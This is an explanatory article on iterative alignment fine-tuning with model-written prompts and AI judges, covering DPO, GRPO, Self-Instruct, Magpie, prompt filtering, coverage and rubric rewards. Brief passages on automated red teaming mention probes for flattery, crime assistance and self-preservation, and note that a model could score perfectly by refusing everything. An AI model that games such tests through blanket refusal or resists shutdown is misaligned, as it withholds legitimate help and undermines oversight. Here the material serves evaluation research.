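# Generating prompts and training signals automatically for repeated alignment fine-tuning

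## What does it mean to train a model on prompts and labels made by AI?

Alignment fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers people as its developers intend, which means helpfully, honestly and without assisting harm. It requires prompts, which are the questions and requests the model responds to during training, and a training signal, which is anything that marks some responses as better than others. In the first systems, people supplied both. Today, a language model often writes the prompts, the model in training answers them, a language model judges the answers, developers use the judged answers to train the next version, and the cycle repeats.

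Fine-tuning is necessary because pretraining, the long first stage, trains a model only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because it extends the pattern of a quiz. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler problem. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert it in half of its answers.

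### Why human prompts and labels ran short

The most obvious reason to use AI labels is that they cost less. In the chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs at least $1 and sometimes more than $10, while an AI label costs less than one cent. Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI judges, cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

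In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human and synthetic preference data, comparing the two at equal budgets. They estimated that a human example costs $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier project, while a synthetic example costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. They then measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. Budgets of $100 to $1,000 bought only 76 to 769 human examples, and even the best human data barely improved the models on helpfulness. Synthetic data produced most of its gain within the first few hundred dollars, and further spending added little. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but did not do so on summarisation for any of them.

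That comparison may make synthetic data look better than it is, because one language model supplied the labels and another did the final scoring, so any bias the two models share counts as quality. The scoring model agreed with one human annotator on 72 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and with another on 76 per cent, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 80 per cent, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task.

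The number and variety of prompts also matter, because a situation that no prompt raises gets no direct training signal. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples in its first training step and between 31,000 and 33,000 prompts in each of the next two, by Lambert's count. Tülu 3, a fully documented open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, most of them synthetic, and about a million preference pairs. Labels also become outdated, because each belongs to a particular response. Once an update has changed what the model tends to produce, the old labels describe behaviour that the new version rarely shows. A procedure with five rounds, each a full cycle of prompting, answering, judging and updating, may need five fresh sets of labels.

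More money would not remove the limits of human judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers fact-check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Individual workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time and a majority vote 80.6 per cent, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, human majority votes were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI rater 60.5 per cent. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

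Experts can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum, and they differed most over suicide and self-harm. Based on interviews, the researchers attributed the differences to coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, one of which prioritized safety while another prioritized keeping the patient engaged.

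Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The psychiatrists don't fit the first half of the rule well, because their differences were systematic. The second half matters more in a loop. The model that labelled helpfulness data for Banerjee and colleagues matched its own majority verdict in 91.9 per cent of repeated votes, so it was consistent, but not necessarily right. When experts disagree on principle, a consistent judge will tend to favour the same principle every time, possibly one that no developer chose.

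### How a label changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, makes a good response $y$ to a prompt $x$ more probable by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. This method needs a source of good responses, but comparing two responses is often easier than writing a good one, so much alignment data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser").

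A reward model is trained on such pairs to give each response a score, $r(x,y)$. The usual way to relate scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. A judge, which serves a similar purpose, is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare responses, often against written criteria.

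Pushing the reward up without limit would go wrong, because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a known model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

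The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from the set $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses $y$ that the policy generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

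The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose one response earns 0.3 more reward than another. With $\beta=0.1$ the optimum multiplies the odds between them by $e^{3}$, about 20, compared with the reference model. With $\beta=1$ it multiplies them by about 1.35.

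Reaching this optimum by reinforcement learning takes a reward model and repeated sampling. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving the formula above for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and Bradley–Terry uses only this difference. What remains is a loss in which the separate reward model no longer appears:

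$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss now averages over the preference pairs and their prompts. The log-ratio $h(y)$ compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model, so it is positive when training has made the response more probable. Minimising the loss raises $h(y_w)$ relative to $h(y_l)$, most strongly for pairs where $h(y_l)$ is still higher.

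*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the above-average responses more probable and the below-average ones less probable, under the same kind of KL penalty.

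The source of the responses matters too. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy rather than an older or different model. In an experiment on mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the current policy with fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model. The two did about equally well early in training, when the policy had changed little, but the on-policy version did better later.

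### The loop as a pipeline

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, divides the making of alignment data into response synthesis (producing candidates), preference evaluation (judging them) and preference instantiation (putting the judgements into a form that a loss function can use). In this scheme the prompt simply arrives from a "task distribution" $P(x)$, and how anyone constructs that distribution stays largely open. When a model writes the prompts, their construction becomes a stage in its own right. With that stage added, one round runs as follows:

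1. Draw prompts from people, a fixed dataset or a language model.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt, usually from the current policy.
3. Score or compare the responses with a judge or reward model.
4. Turn the scores into preference pairs, or keep them as rewards.
5. Update the policy with DPO, GRPO or supervised fine-tuning.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Banerjee and colleagues ran steps 1 to 5 once. An 8-billion-parameter model received a random persona, wrote a user's opening message in that character and built a conversation of up to three turns. The same model then wrote two candidates for the final response. A larger model compared each pair 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority verdict became the label. For the helpfulness data, generating the prompts and responses cost $15.56 and labelling them cost $1,052.67. The data were off-policy because the model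 that wrote the responses was not one of the three that the team then trained.

Song stresses that each stage limits the next. Even an excellent judge can extract little training signal from nearly identical candidates, and an aggressive update can narrow the policy's range of responses, leaving less to compare in the next round. With on-policy sampling, the loop may also amplify the errors of a weak starting policy.

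### One prompt, worked through

Suppose the prompt comes from someone whose sister has asked for an opinion on her novel. They found it dull and want to know what to say. The policy produces four responses, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10 for honesty and helpfulness.

| Response | Score | Difference from average (4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A: praise the book warmly | 3 | −1.5 |
| B: tell her flatly that it is dull | 5 | +0.5 |
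| C: name a part that worked and one specific weakness | 8 | +3.5 |
| D: decline to advise on family matters | 2 | −2.5 |

A simple rule pairs the responses with the highest and lowest scores, so C becomes the chosen response and D the rejected one. This pair mostly trains the policy not to refuse, whereas pairing C with A, using the same scores, would train it to prefer honesty to flattery. GRPO would use all four responses, with weights of about −0.7, +0.2, +1.5 and −1.1 after dividing by the standard deviation of 2.3.

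Now take the DPO loss for C and D partway through training, with $\beta=0.1$. Let the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be +2 for C and −1 for D. The policy then makes C about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and D about 0.37 times as probable. The margin inside the logistic function is

$$0.1\times\big(2-(-1)\big)=0.3,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)=-\log 0.574\approx 0.55$. At the start of training both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2\approx 0.69$. A twentyfold shift in the odds between the two responses has therefore cut the loss by only a fifth, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take log-ratios about 22.5 apart. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on whether the judge was right. Had it given the flattering response the top score, the same loss would have trained flattery.

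### From human feedback to self-judging models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was first used on control problems, then on language models from around 2019. By 2022 InstructGPT had set the standard recipe: supervised fine-tuning on mostly human-written examples, a reward model trained on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning. Also in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a model guided by written principles to produce the comparisons, and Lambert credits it with starting the wider field of AI feedback. Self-Instruct, published that year, had a model generate new instructions from a small set of seed tasks. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) had the model being trained judge its own responses over repeated rounds. As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, although Lambert notes that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a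 competitive advantage.

### Three choices that define a loop

Procedures that share all six steps can still behave very differently, depending on who writes the prompts, who judges the responses and what stays fixed from one round to the next.

| Procedure | Who writes the prompts | Who judges | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it | An existing dataset | People | Everything but the policy; one round |
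| Banerjee and colleagues, synthetic data | A model given personas | A separate, larger model | Everything but the policy; one round |
| Iterative GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | An existing set of questions | A reward model | The questions; the reward model and reference model both change |

The prompt writer determines which situations training covers, and the judge determines which responses count as better in those situations. The judge may be a person, a separate model or the model being trained. A developer can choose the prompt writer and the judge independently, so a model may write prompts for human labellers or judge responses to prompts that people wrote.

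What stays fixed is easier to overlook. In the iterative version of GRPO, each iteration makes the current policy the new reference model and continues training the reward model on fresh samples, with 10 per cent of older data mixed in. The formula for the best policy shows what resetting the reference model does. Suppose that the reward stays the same and that every round reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a constant. The second round starts from that result and multiplies by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, and after $T$ rounds

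$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A single round with the penalty weight cut to $\beta/T$ would give the same policy. If two responses differ by 0.3 in reward and $\beta=0.1$, one round multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by about 20, and three rounds multiply them by about 8,100. If the original reference model were kept, the factor would stay at about 20 regardless of the number of rounds. A loop that resets its reference model can therefore apply the full KL penalty in every round and still end far from the starting model, unless something else limits the drift, such as a fixed judge or a store of human-written or verified examples (anchor data).

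## How can a model write its own training prompts?

The easiest way to get prompts from a language model is to ask for them, but the model soon repeats itself. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google, for user questions with no further guidance, and 45.7 per cent of the results were repeats. Most methods therefore vary the model's input for each new prompt. The input may be a few example prompts, an older prompt to make harder, a description of a person or a passage from a web page. In the methods below, training changes the policy but not the model that writes the prompts.

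### Growing a large set from a few examples

Much later work builds on a procedure that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, applied to GPT-3, a model with no fine-tuning:

1. The researchers write 175 tasks, each with an example answer, as the starting pool.
2. A script draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
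3. GPT-3 writes an answer to each new instruction, along with any input text the task needs.
4. A filter discards any instruction that is too similar to one in the pool, or that mentions images, graphs or other things the model cannot process.
5. The remaining instructions join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

The filter measures similarity by ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In its usual form, if that sequence has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the score is $2\ell/(m+n)$. Self-Instruct keeps an instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against everything in the pool. Suppose the pool contains "Write a polite email asking my landlord to fix the heating". The same sentence with "window" in place of "heating" scores 0.91, so the filter drops it. "How do I get my landlord to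 repair the heating" scores 0.48 and stays, although it is nearly the same request.

The procedure produced 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them raised its score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. In a check of 200 examples, 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable. Human ratings of the trained model almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, whereas replacing the answers with a stronger model's improved the results by 10 per cent.

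*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adds a planning step. The model reads two example prompts from the same subject area, lists what they have in common, plans a new prompt and then writes it. With the same training on 5,000 prompts from each method, models averaged 53.9 on two chat benchmarks using planned prompts and 47.4 using Self-Instruct prompts. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) instead replaces some of the seed prompts with newer ones, based on training logs.

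### Making prompts harder

People who write training prompts tend to write easy ones, which *WizardLM* (2023) tentatively attributes to fatigue and a shortage of experts. It introduces Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrites existing prompts. Five of its six operations make a prompt more demanding, for example by adding a constraint, replacing a general concept with a specific one or requiring more steps of reasoning. The sixth writes a new and rarer prompt in the same domain. A request for a dinner recipe might become a request for a nut-free recipe, and in the next round for a nut-free recipe that needs only one pan. Each rewrite is allowed to add only 10 to 20 words, because the researchers expected a set full of extremely complex prompts to harm generalisation.

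Four rounds turned 52,000 prompts made by Self-Instruct into 250,000. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 70,000 of them and compared it with Vicuna, which has the same base model but was trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Human annotators gave the new model a win rate 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a test the researchers had built to include more hard instructions, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test. Much of the advantage may therefore be limited to hard requests.

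Someone also has to decide what "harder" means in each field when using the six operations. For example, asking for a faster algorithm makes sense in programming but not in conversation. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) leaves this decision to the model, which lists ways to complicate an instruction, plans the rewrite, carries it out and reviews the result. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving for RL of LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses reward signals during training to prioritise prompts.

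### Sampling the user's side of the conversation

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with one marker before the user's message and another before the response. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 models only the marker that opens the user's turn. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the models wrote a user's message. Random sampling produces a different message each time, without seed prompts or instructions, and the same model then answers it.

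The method produced 3 million examples from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion one, at $0.12 and $1.10 per thousand respectively. Writing the 3 million prompts took about an hour and a half on a single server, and answering them took 50 hours. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the small base model on 300,000 filtered examples from the large one. They tested the result on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares responses with a reference model's. After an adjustment for length, the fine-tuned model won 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 22.9 per cent for Meta's own chat version and 14.6 per cent for a version trained on WildChat, a collection of 652,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The WildChat comparison is weak evidence about the prompts, because OpenAI's models wrote the answers in WildChat and Llama 3 wrote those in Magpie.

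Magpie prompts are also skewed towards requests for information, which made up more than half of those from the large model, while few called for reasoning. This skew carried over to the trained model, which solved only 47.9 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, against 71.7 per cent for Meta's version. Adding 150,000 generated examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1 per cent, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap.

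### Supplying a persona, keywords or a document

A persona is a short description of a person, such as a retired nurse or a chess coach, whose role the model takes when writing. Yin and colleagues took personas from a large public collection and allowed one question from each. Repeats fell from 45.7 to 0.7 per cent, and the win rate after training rose from 62.5 to 72.3 per cent. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) use keywords in a similar way in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, giving the prompt writer three words from a random web paragraph.

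Writing prompts from whole documents brings in more material from outside the model. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) trains a model to read a web passage and write an instruction that the passage would answer, so both the subject and the answer come from people. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) presents a million prompts based on real material and compares their variety of vocabulary with that of other datasets. Its prompts scored 77.2, above seven other synthetic sets (53.0 to 73.9) but below the human-written prompts in WildChat (86.6). Prompts written by people are not always more varied, since the shared ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna scored only 59.9.

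### Prompts that look for failures

General-purpose prompts rarely cover the situations that worry developers most. In the Magpie data, a safety classifier flagged less than 1 per cent of examples as unsafe, mostly for doubtful medical, legal or financial advice. It flagged violent crime in about 0.001 per cent of the larger set, or roughly 30 of its 3 million examples. Such data are safe to publish, but a policy trained on them gets almost no practice in declining harmful requests.

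Automated red teaming uses models to search for another model's failures. A developer names a kind of failure, such as flattery or help with a crime, perhaps from a written statement of values. A generator writes many situations in which the failure could occur, the policy responds, and a judge marks the responses that fail. The developer can use these cases to test the policy or to train it further, with the failed response as the rejected one and a better response as the chosen one. Scenario generators do the same for longer situations, such as an agent with a task and a set of tools. The set of prompts also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

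The format of a prompt affects how much one can trust the result. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses two-option questions from Perez and colleagues (2022) to test for self-preservation, for instance by asking about being switched off. A simple program can score the answers by reading the chosen letter, but a letter is weak evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a long task. For harmful requests, the paper uses free-form responses, which a judge model has to score.

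A developer can only name failures that someone has thought of. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) instead takes its targets from the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. The method writes prompts for each feature on a list of safety-related features, then checks that the prompts activate it. These prompts covered 99.74 per cent of the list, while the same number of unguided safety prompts, or of samples from an existing safety dataset, left a substantial part uncovered. The comparison favours *Qwen-Scope* because its method directly targets coverage, which is also what is being scored. The list also contains only features that the model already has, so it would miss any danger that the model does not represent.

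### Filtering the results

Another model, given instructions, usually checks whether prompts are valid. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), the checking model must confirm that a prompt could occur in ordinary use and makes sense without outside material, and it must reject doubtful cases. Comparing words is not enough to find duplicates. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, first removes duplicate prompts, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. It then converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meaning, and keeps one prompt from each group with close embeddings. This second step could catch the two requests about the landlord's heating.

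A prompt's difficulty matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If every response earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) therefore skips math problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *SeRL* (2025) doesn't need known answers to filter prompts, since it drops those on which the policy's responses agree too much or too little.

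Open-ended requests have no majority answer. In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume that a poor prompt produces responses that are low in quality and vary widely. Their filter, RIP, therefore uses the reward of the rejected response and the gap between that reward and the chosen response's. With Llama 3.1 8B, filtering raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9.4 per cent and results on two other chat benchmarks by similar amounts, according to the conference version.

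Filters can also remove the rare requests that a developer most needs. Evol-Instruct discards a prompt if the response is short and contains the word "sorry", on the theory that the model struggled with it. In harmlessness training, this rule would delete many requests that the model had rightly refused. The *RMGAP* filter drops any prompt with non-Latin script or emojis. *CoT-Self-Instruct* found that applying a single RIP threshold to all prompts shifted the mix of topics, because typical scores differ between topics. It instead generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples and kept the best one.

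Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, is hard to trace once prompts pass from one dataset to another. Wang and colleagues wrote their seeds without consulting the test set and then checked the two for overlap. Dong and colleagues list TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, among the sources of UltraFeedback, a popular set of 61,000 prompts. In Yin and colleagues' results, training a Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback raised its TruthfulQA score by 12.2 points and lowered its GSM8K score by 20. A Gemma model trained on such data scored about a point lower on TruthfulQA, so overlap does not guarantee a gain, but the overlap still makes the Llama result poor evidence of greater honesty.

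### Measuring coverage

Most measures of coverage start from embeddings. The distance between two prompts with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is commonly

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Xu and colleagues measured how far each prompt lies from its nearest neighbour, which mainly detects near-duplicates. Dong and colleagues averaged each prompt's similarity to all the others in a sample of 1,000, and their keyword prompts came out more varied than those of Self-Instruct and UltraFeedback.

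These two numbers can give different impressions of the same set. A set made of 500 copies of one cooking question and 500 copies of one programming question has a nearest-neighbour distance of zero, but its average distance could look respectable. Neither number shows whether a particular kind of request is present. Xu and colleagues also mapped 10,000 prompts from each of four datasets in two dimensions, and Magpie covered the area of the other three. But a sample of that size would probably miss a kind of request that makes up one prompt in 100,000.

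Diverse synthetic data does not necessarily resemble real users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that randomly chosen WildChat users were not necessarily more diverse than synthetic ones, partly because many real users talk only about coding. However, the pool of real logs was large enough to select a more diverse group from.

Counting topics is easier to interpret, provided the list of topics comes from real use. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 generated questions for a search system with 322 that students had asked. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5 per cent of the real set, but the generated set had none. The first 165 generated questions covered 93 per cent of the categories in the full generated set, so a count based on the generated questions alone would have suggested nearly complete coverage.

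### Do the model's blind spots carry over?

The main worry about generated prompts is that a model mostly writes about subjects it already represents well. Subjects it represents badly would then be missing from the prompts, and training would never correct its answers on them. Wang and colleagues raised a version of this worry about their own method, Self-Instruct, and expected most of its gains to be on tasks common in pretraining text.

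Whether a larger set helps depends on how rare the missing request is. If the model generates that request with probability $p$, then $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$. If $p$ is one in 100,000, a set of 300,000 prompts has a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If $p$ is one in 10 million, the chance is 97 per cent, and a set ten times as large would still miss it about three times in four.

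The evidence on real gaps fits the second case better. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity. Generating more samples of the same kind did not make up for the generator's weaknesses, but writing prompts from real samples helped. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared nine counselling-dialogue datasets with a real one. All nine showed less variety in how a person's distress changed over the conversation, and one pattern, such as steady improvement, dominated several of the synthetic sets. Structured plans and detailed patient descriptions increased the variety.

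Generated requests also differ in form. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found a similar difference in a deployed search system. As a result, tests on generated queries implied that over 90 per cent needed help from a language model, when only 27.8 per cent of real ones did. Both studies concern search rather than alignment, but a policy trained only on complete, well-formed requests would get little practice in interpreting vague ones. Fine-tuning may contribute to the difference. In a preliminary test with one small Qwen model, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that the pretrained version imitated real users more closely than the fine-tuned one.

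Generated prompts have still done well in training. The *CoT-Self-Instruct* experiment compares them most directly with real prompts, because it used the same procedure for both. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked a preference pair from them. Llama was then trained with DPO on 5,000 such pairs. The scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, with GPT-4 models as judges. Before DPO, Llama scored 27.1.

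| Source of prompts | No filter | RIP filter |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| *CoT-Self-Instruct* | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Ordinary Self-Instruct prompts did about as well as real ones, and planning produced the clear advantage. But the generator's examples were 4,000 filtered WildChat prompts, so the experiment compares real prompts with prompts a model derived from real ones. Both benchmarks also measure general answer quality, and neither was designed to test honesty, refusals or rare requests.

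Two other comparisons are harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues' persona prompts beat UltraFeedback prompts by 72.3 to 55.8 per cent, but UltraFeedback mixes real and synthetic sources, and the researchers attribute its lower score to mathematics questions that the model could not judge reliably. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found that models trained on generated data did worse than models trained on real datasets of the same size, even when the generated data covered a larger region of embedding space that included the real data. In that experiment, however, the answers differed as well as the questions.

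None of these studies tested the worry directly by training one policy on real prompts and another on generated ones, then comparing them on the kinds of request the generator had missed. The closest evidence is Magpie's weakness in mathematics, which its developers could find and partly fix because a mathematics benchmark already existed.

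## How can answers be judged without human labellers?

Usually, another language model judges which of the policy's answers to a generated prompt is better. Developers can also get labels from a checklist, the procedure that produced the answers, the probabilities of a model they have already trained, agreement among samples, or a short program. Whether a source's mistakes are systematic can matter more than how often it makes them, because the loop trains on those mistakes again in every round.

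### Asking a model to compare or score

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) puts a language model in the human labeller's place. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of labeller directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Their labelling prompt contains instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers don't wait for a written verdict. They read the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, and compute

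$$P(\text{first answer is better})=\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}.$$

If the judge model gives "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.30, the label is 0.6 in favour of the first answer. This soft label keeps the judge's uncertainty, which a plain "1" would lose. A reward model then learns to predict the soft label.

When judging pairs of summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human preference 78.0 per cent of the time and the smallest 62.7 per cent. Human labellers of that dataset agreed with each other 73 to 77 per cent of the time, but the comparison favours the large model because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident. Asking the judge to reason before choosing usually raised agreement slightly. Adding eight worked examples lowered agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent, and averaging over several sampled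 chains of reasoning also lowered it.

The two trained policies did about equally well at summarisation. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's in 71 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the human-feedback policy's in 73 per cent. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for length cut these figures to 59 and 61 per cent. RLAIF did better on harmlessness, with 88 per cent of its responses rated harmless, compared with 76 per cent for human feedback.

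A judge can also score answers one at a time. In a direct version of RLAIF, the model rates an answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average weighted by probability,

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x),$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This removes the reward model, which goes stale as the policy changes. With the same small labeller, evaluators preferred the direct version's summaries 60 per cent of the time.

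### Rubrics written by a model

An overall score leaves the judge to decide what counts. A rubric sets out the criteria, and Lambert describes rubric rewards as a more recent extension of AI feedback to tasks with no checkable answer. In the form that *EvoRubrics* (2026) uses, each criterion $k$ has a description and a weight $w_k$, which is negative for undesirable properties. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the score is

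$$S=\frac{1}{W^+}\sum_{k\,\text{met}} w_k,$$

where $W^+$ is the sum of the positive weights.

For the earlier request for advice about a sister's dull novel, a model might write four criteria: names a specific weakness (+4), mentions something that worked (+3), suggests wording to use with her (+3), and recommends false praise (−5). The response that named one strength and one weakness scores 7/10, the one that recommended warm praise scores −5/10, and the refusal scores 0. Without the last criterion, the response recommending praise and the refusal would both have scored 0, however carefully the judge read them.

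Judge models seem to work well on narrow questions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge model checked 90 responses, each for one specific violation. The judge agreed with the people 86.7 per cent of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the judge applies a criterion much as people do, but it doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones.

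*EvoLM* (2026) trains a model to write the criteria for judging answers. A generator $\rho$ produces a rubric $r=\rho(q)$ for each question $q$, and a fixed judge returns a score $J(q,r,a)$ between 0 and 1 for each answer $a$. The generator is rewarded when these scores rank preference pairs correctly, so it gets no reward for criteria that every answer meets. *EvoRubrics* also updates its rubrics during training, because fixed rubrics stop separating the answers as the policy changes, and GRPO cannot learn when all the answers to a question get the same reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator as risks of changing the rubric.

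### Labels from the way a pair was made

Sometimes the way two answers are produced implies which one is better. A model can draft an answer, criticise it and revise it, and the revision then becomes the chosen response and the draft the rejected one. A developer can also request one answer with an instruction to be honest and another without it, or pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Song includes self-play methods that need no outside judge, such as SPIN, which treats a human-written answer as chosen and the model's own attempt as rejected.

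Such labels take almost no work beyond generating the answers, but they are right only where the procedure worked, and nobody checks the individual pairs. The two answers may also differ in unintended ways. For example, revising for honesty might make an answer more honest in 60 per cent of cases but add an apology in 90 per cent. DPO uses only the two texts and the label, so the apology is the more consistent difference for the model to learn. A judge could remove pairs in which the revision is no better, but its errors would then enter the data.

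### The reward inside a DPO-trained model

Because DPO expresses the reward through the policy and its reference model, the two models together can score new answers once training is over. Without the constant that cancels between answers to the same prompt, this implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

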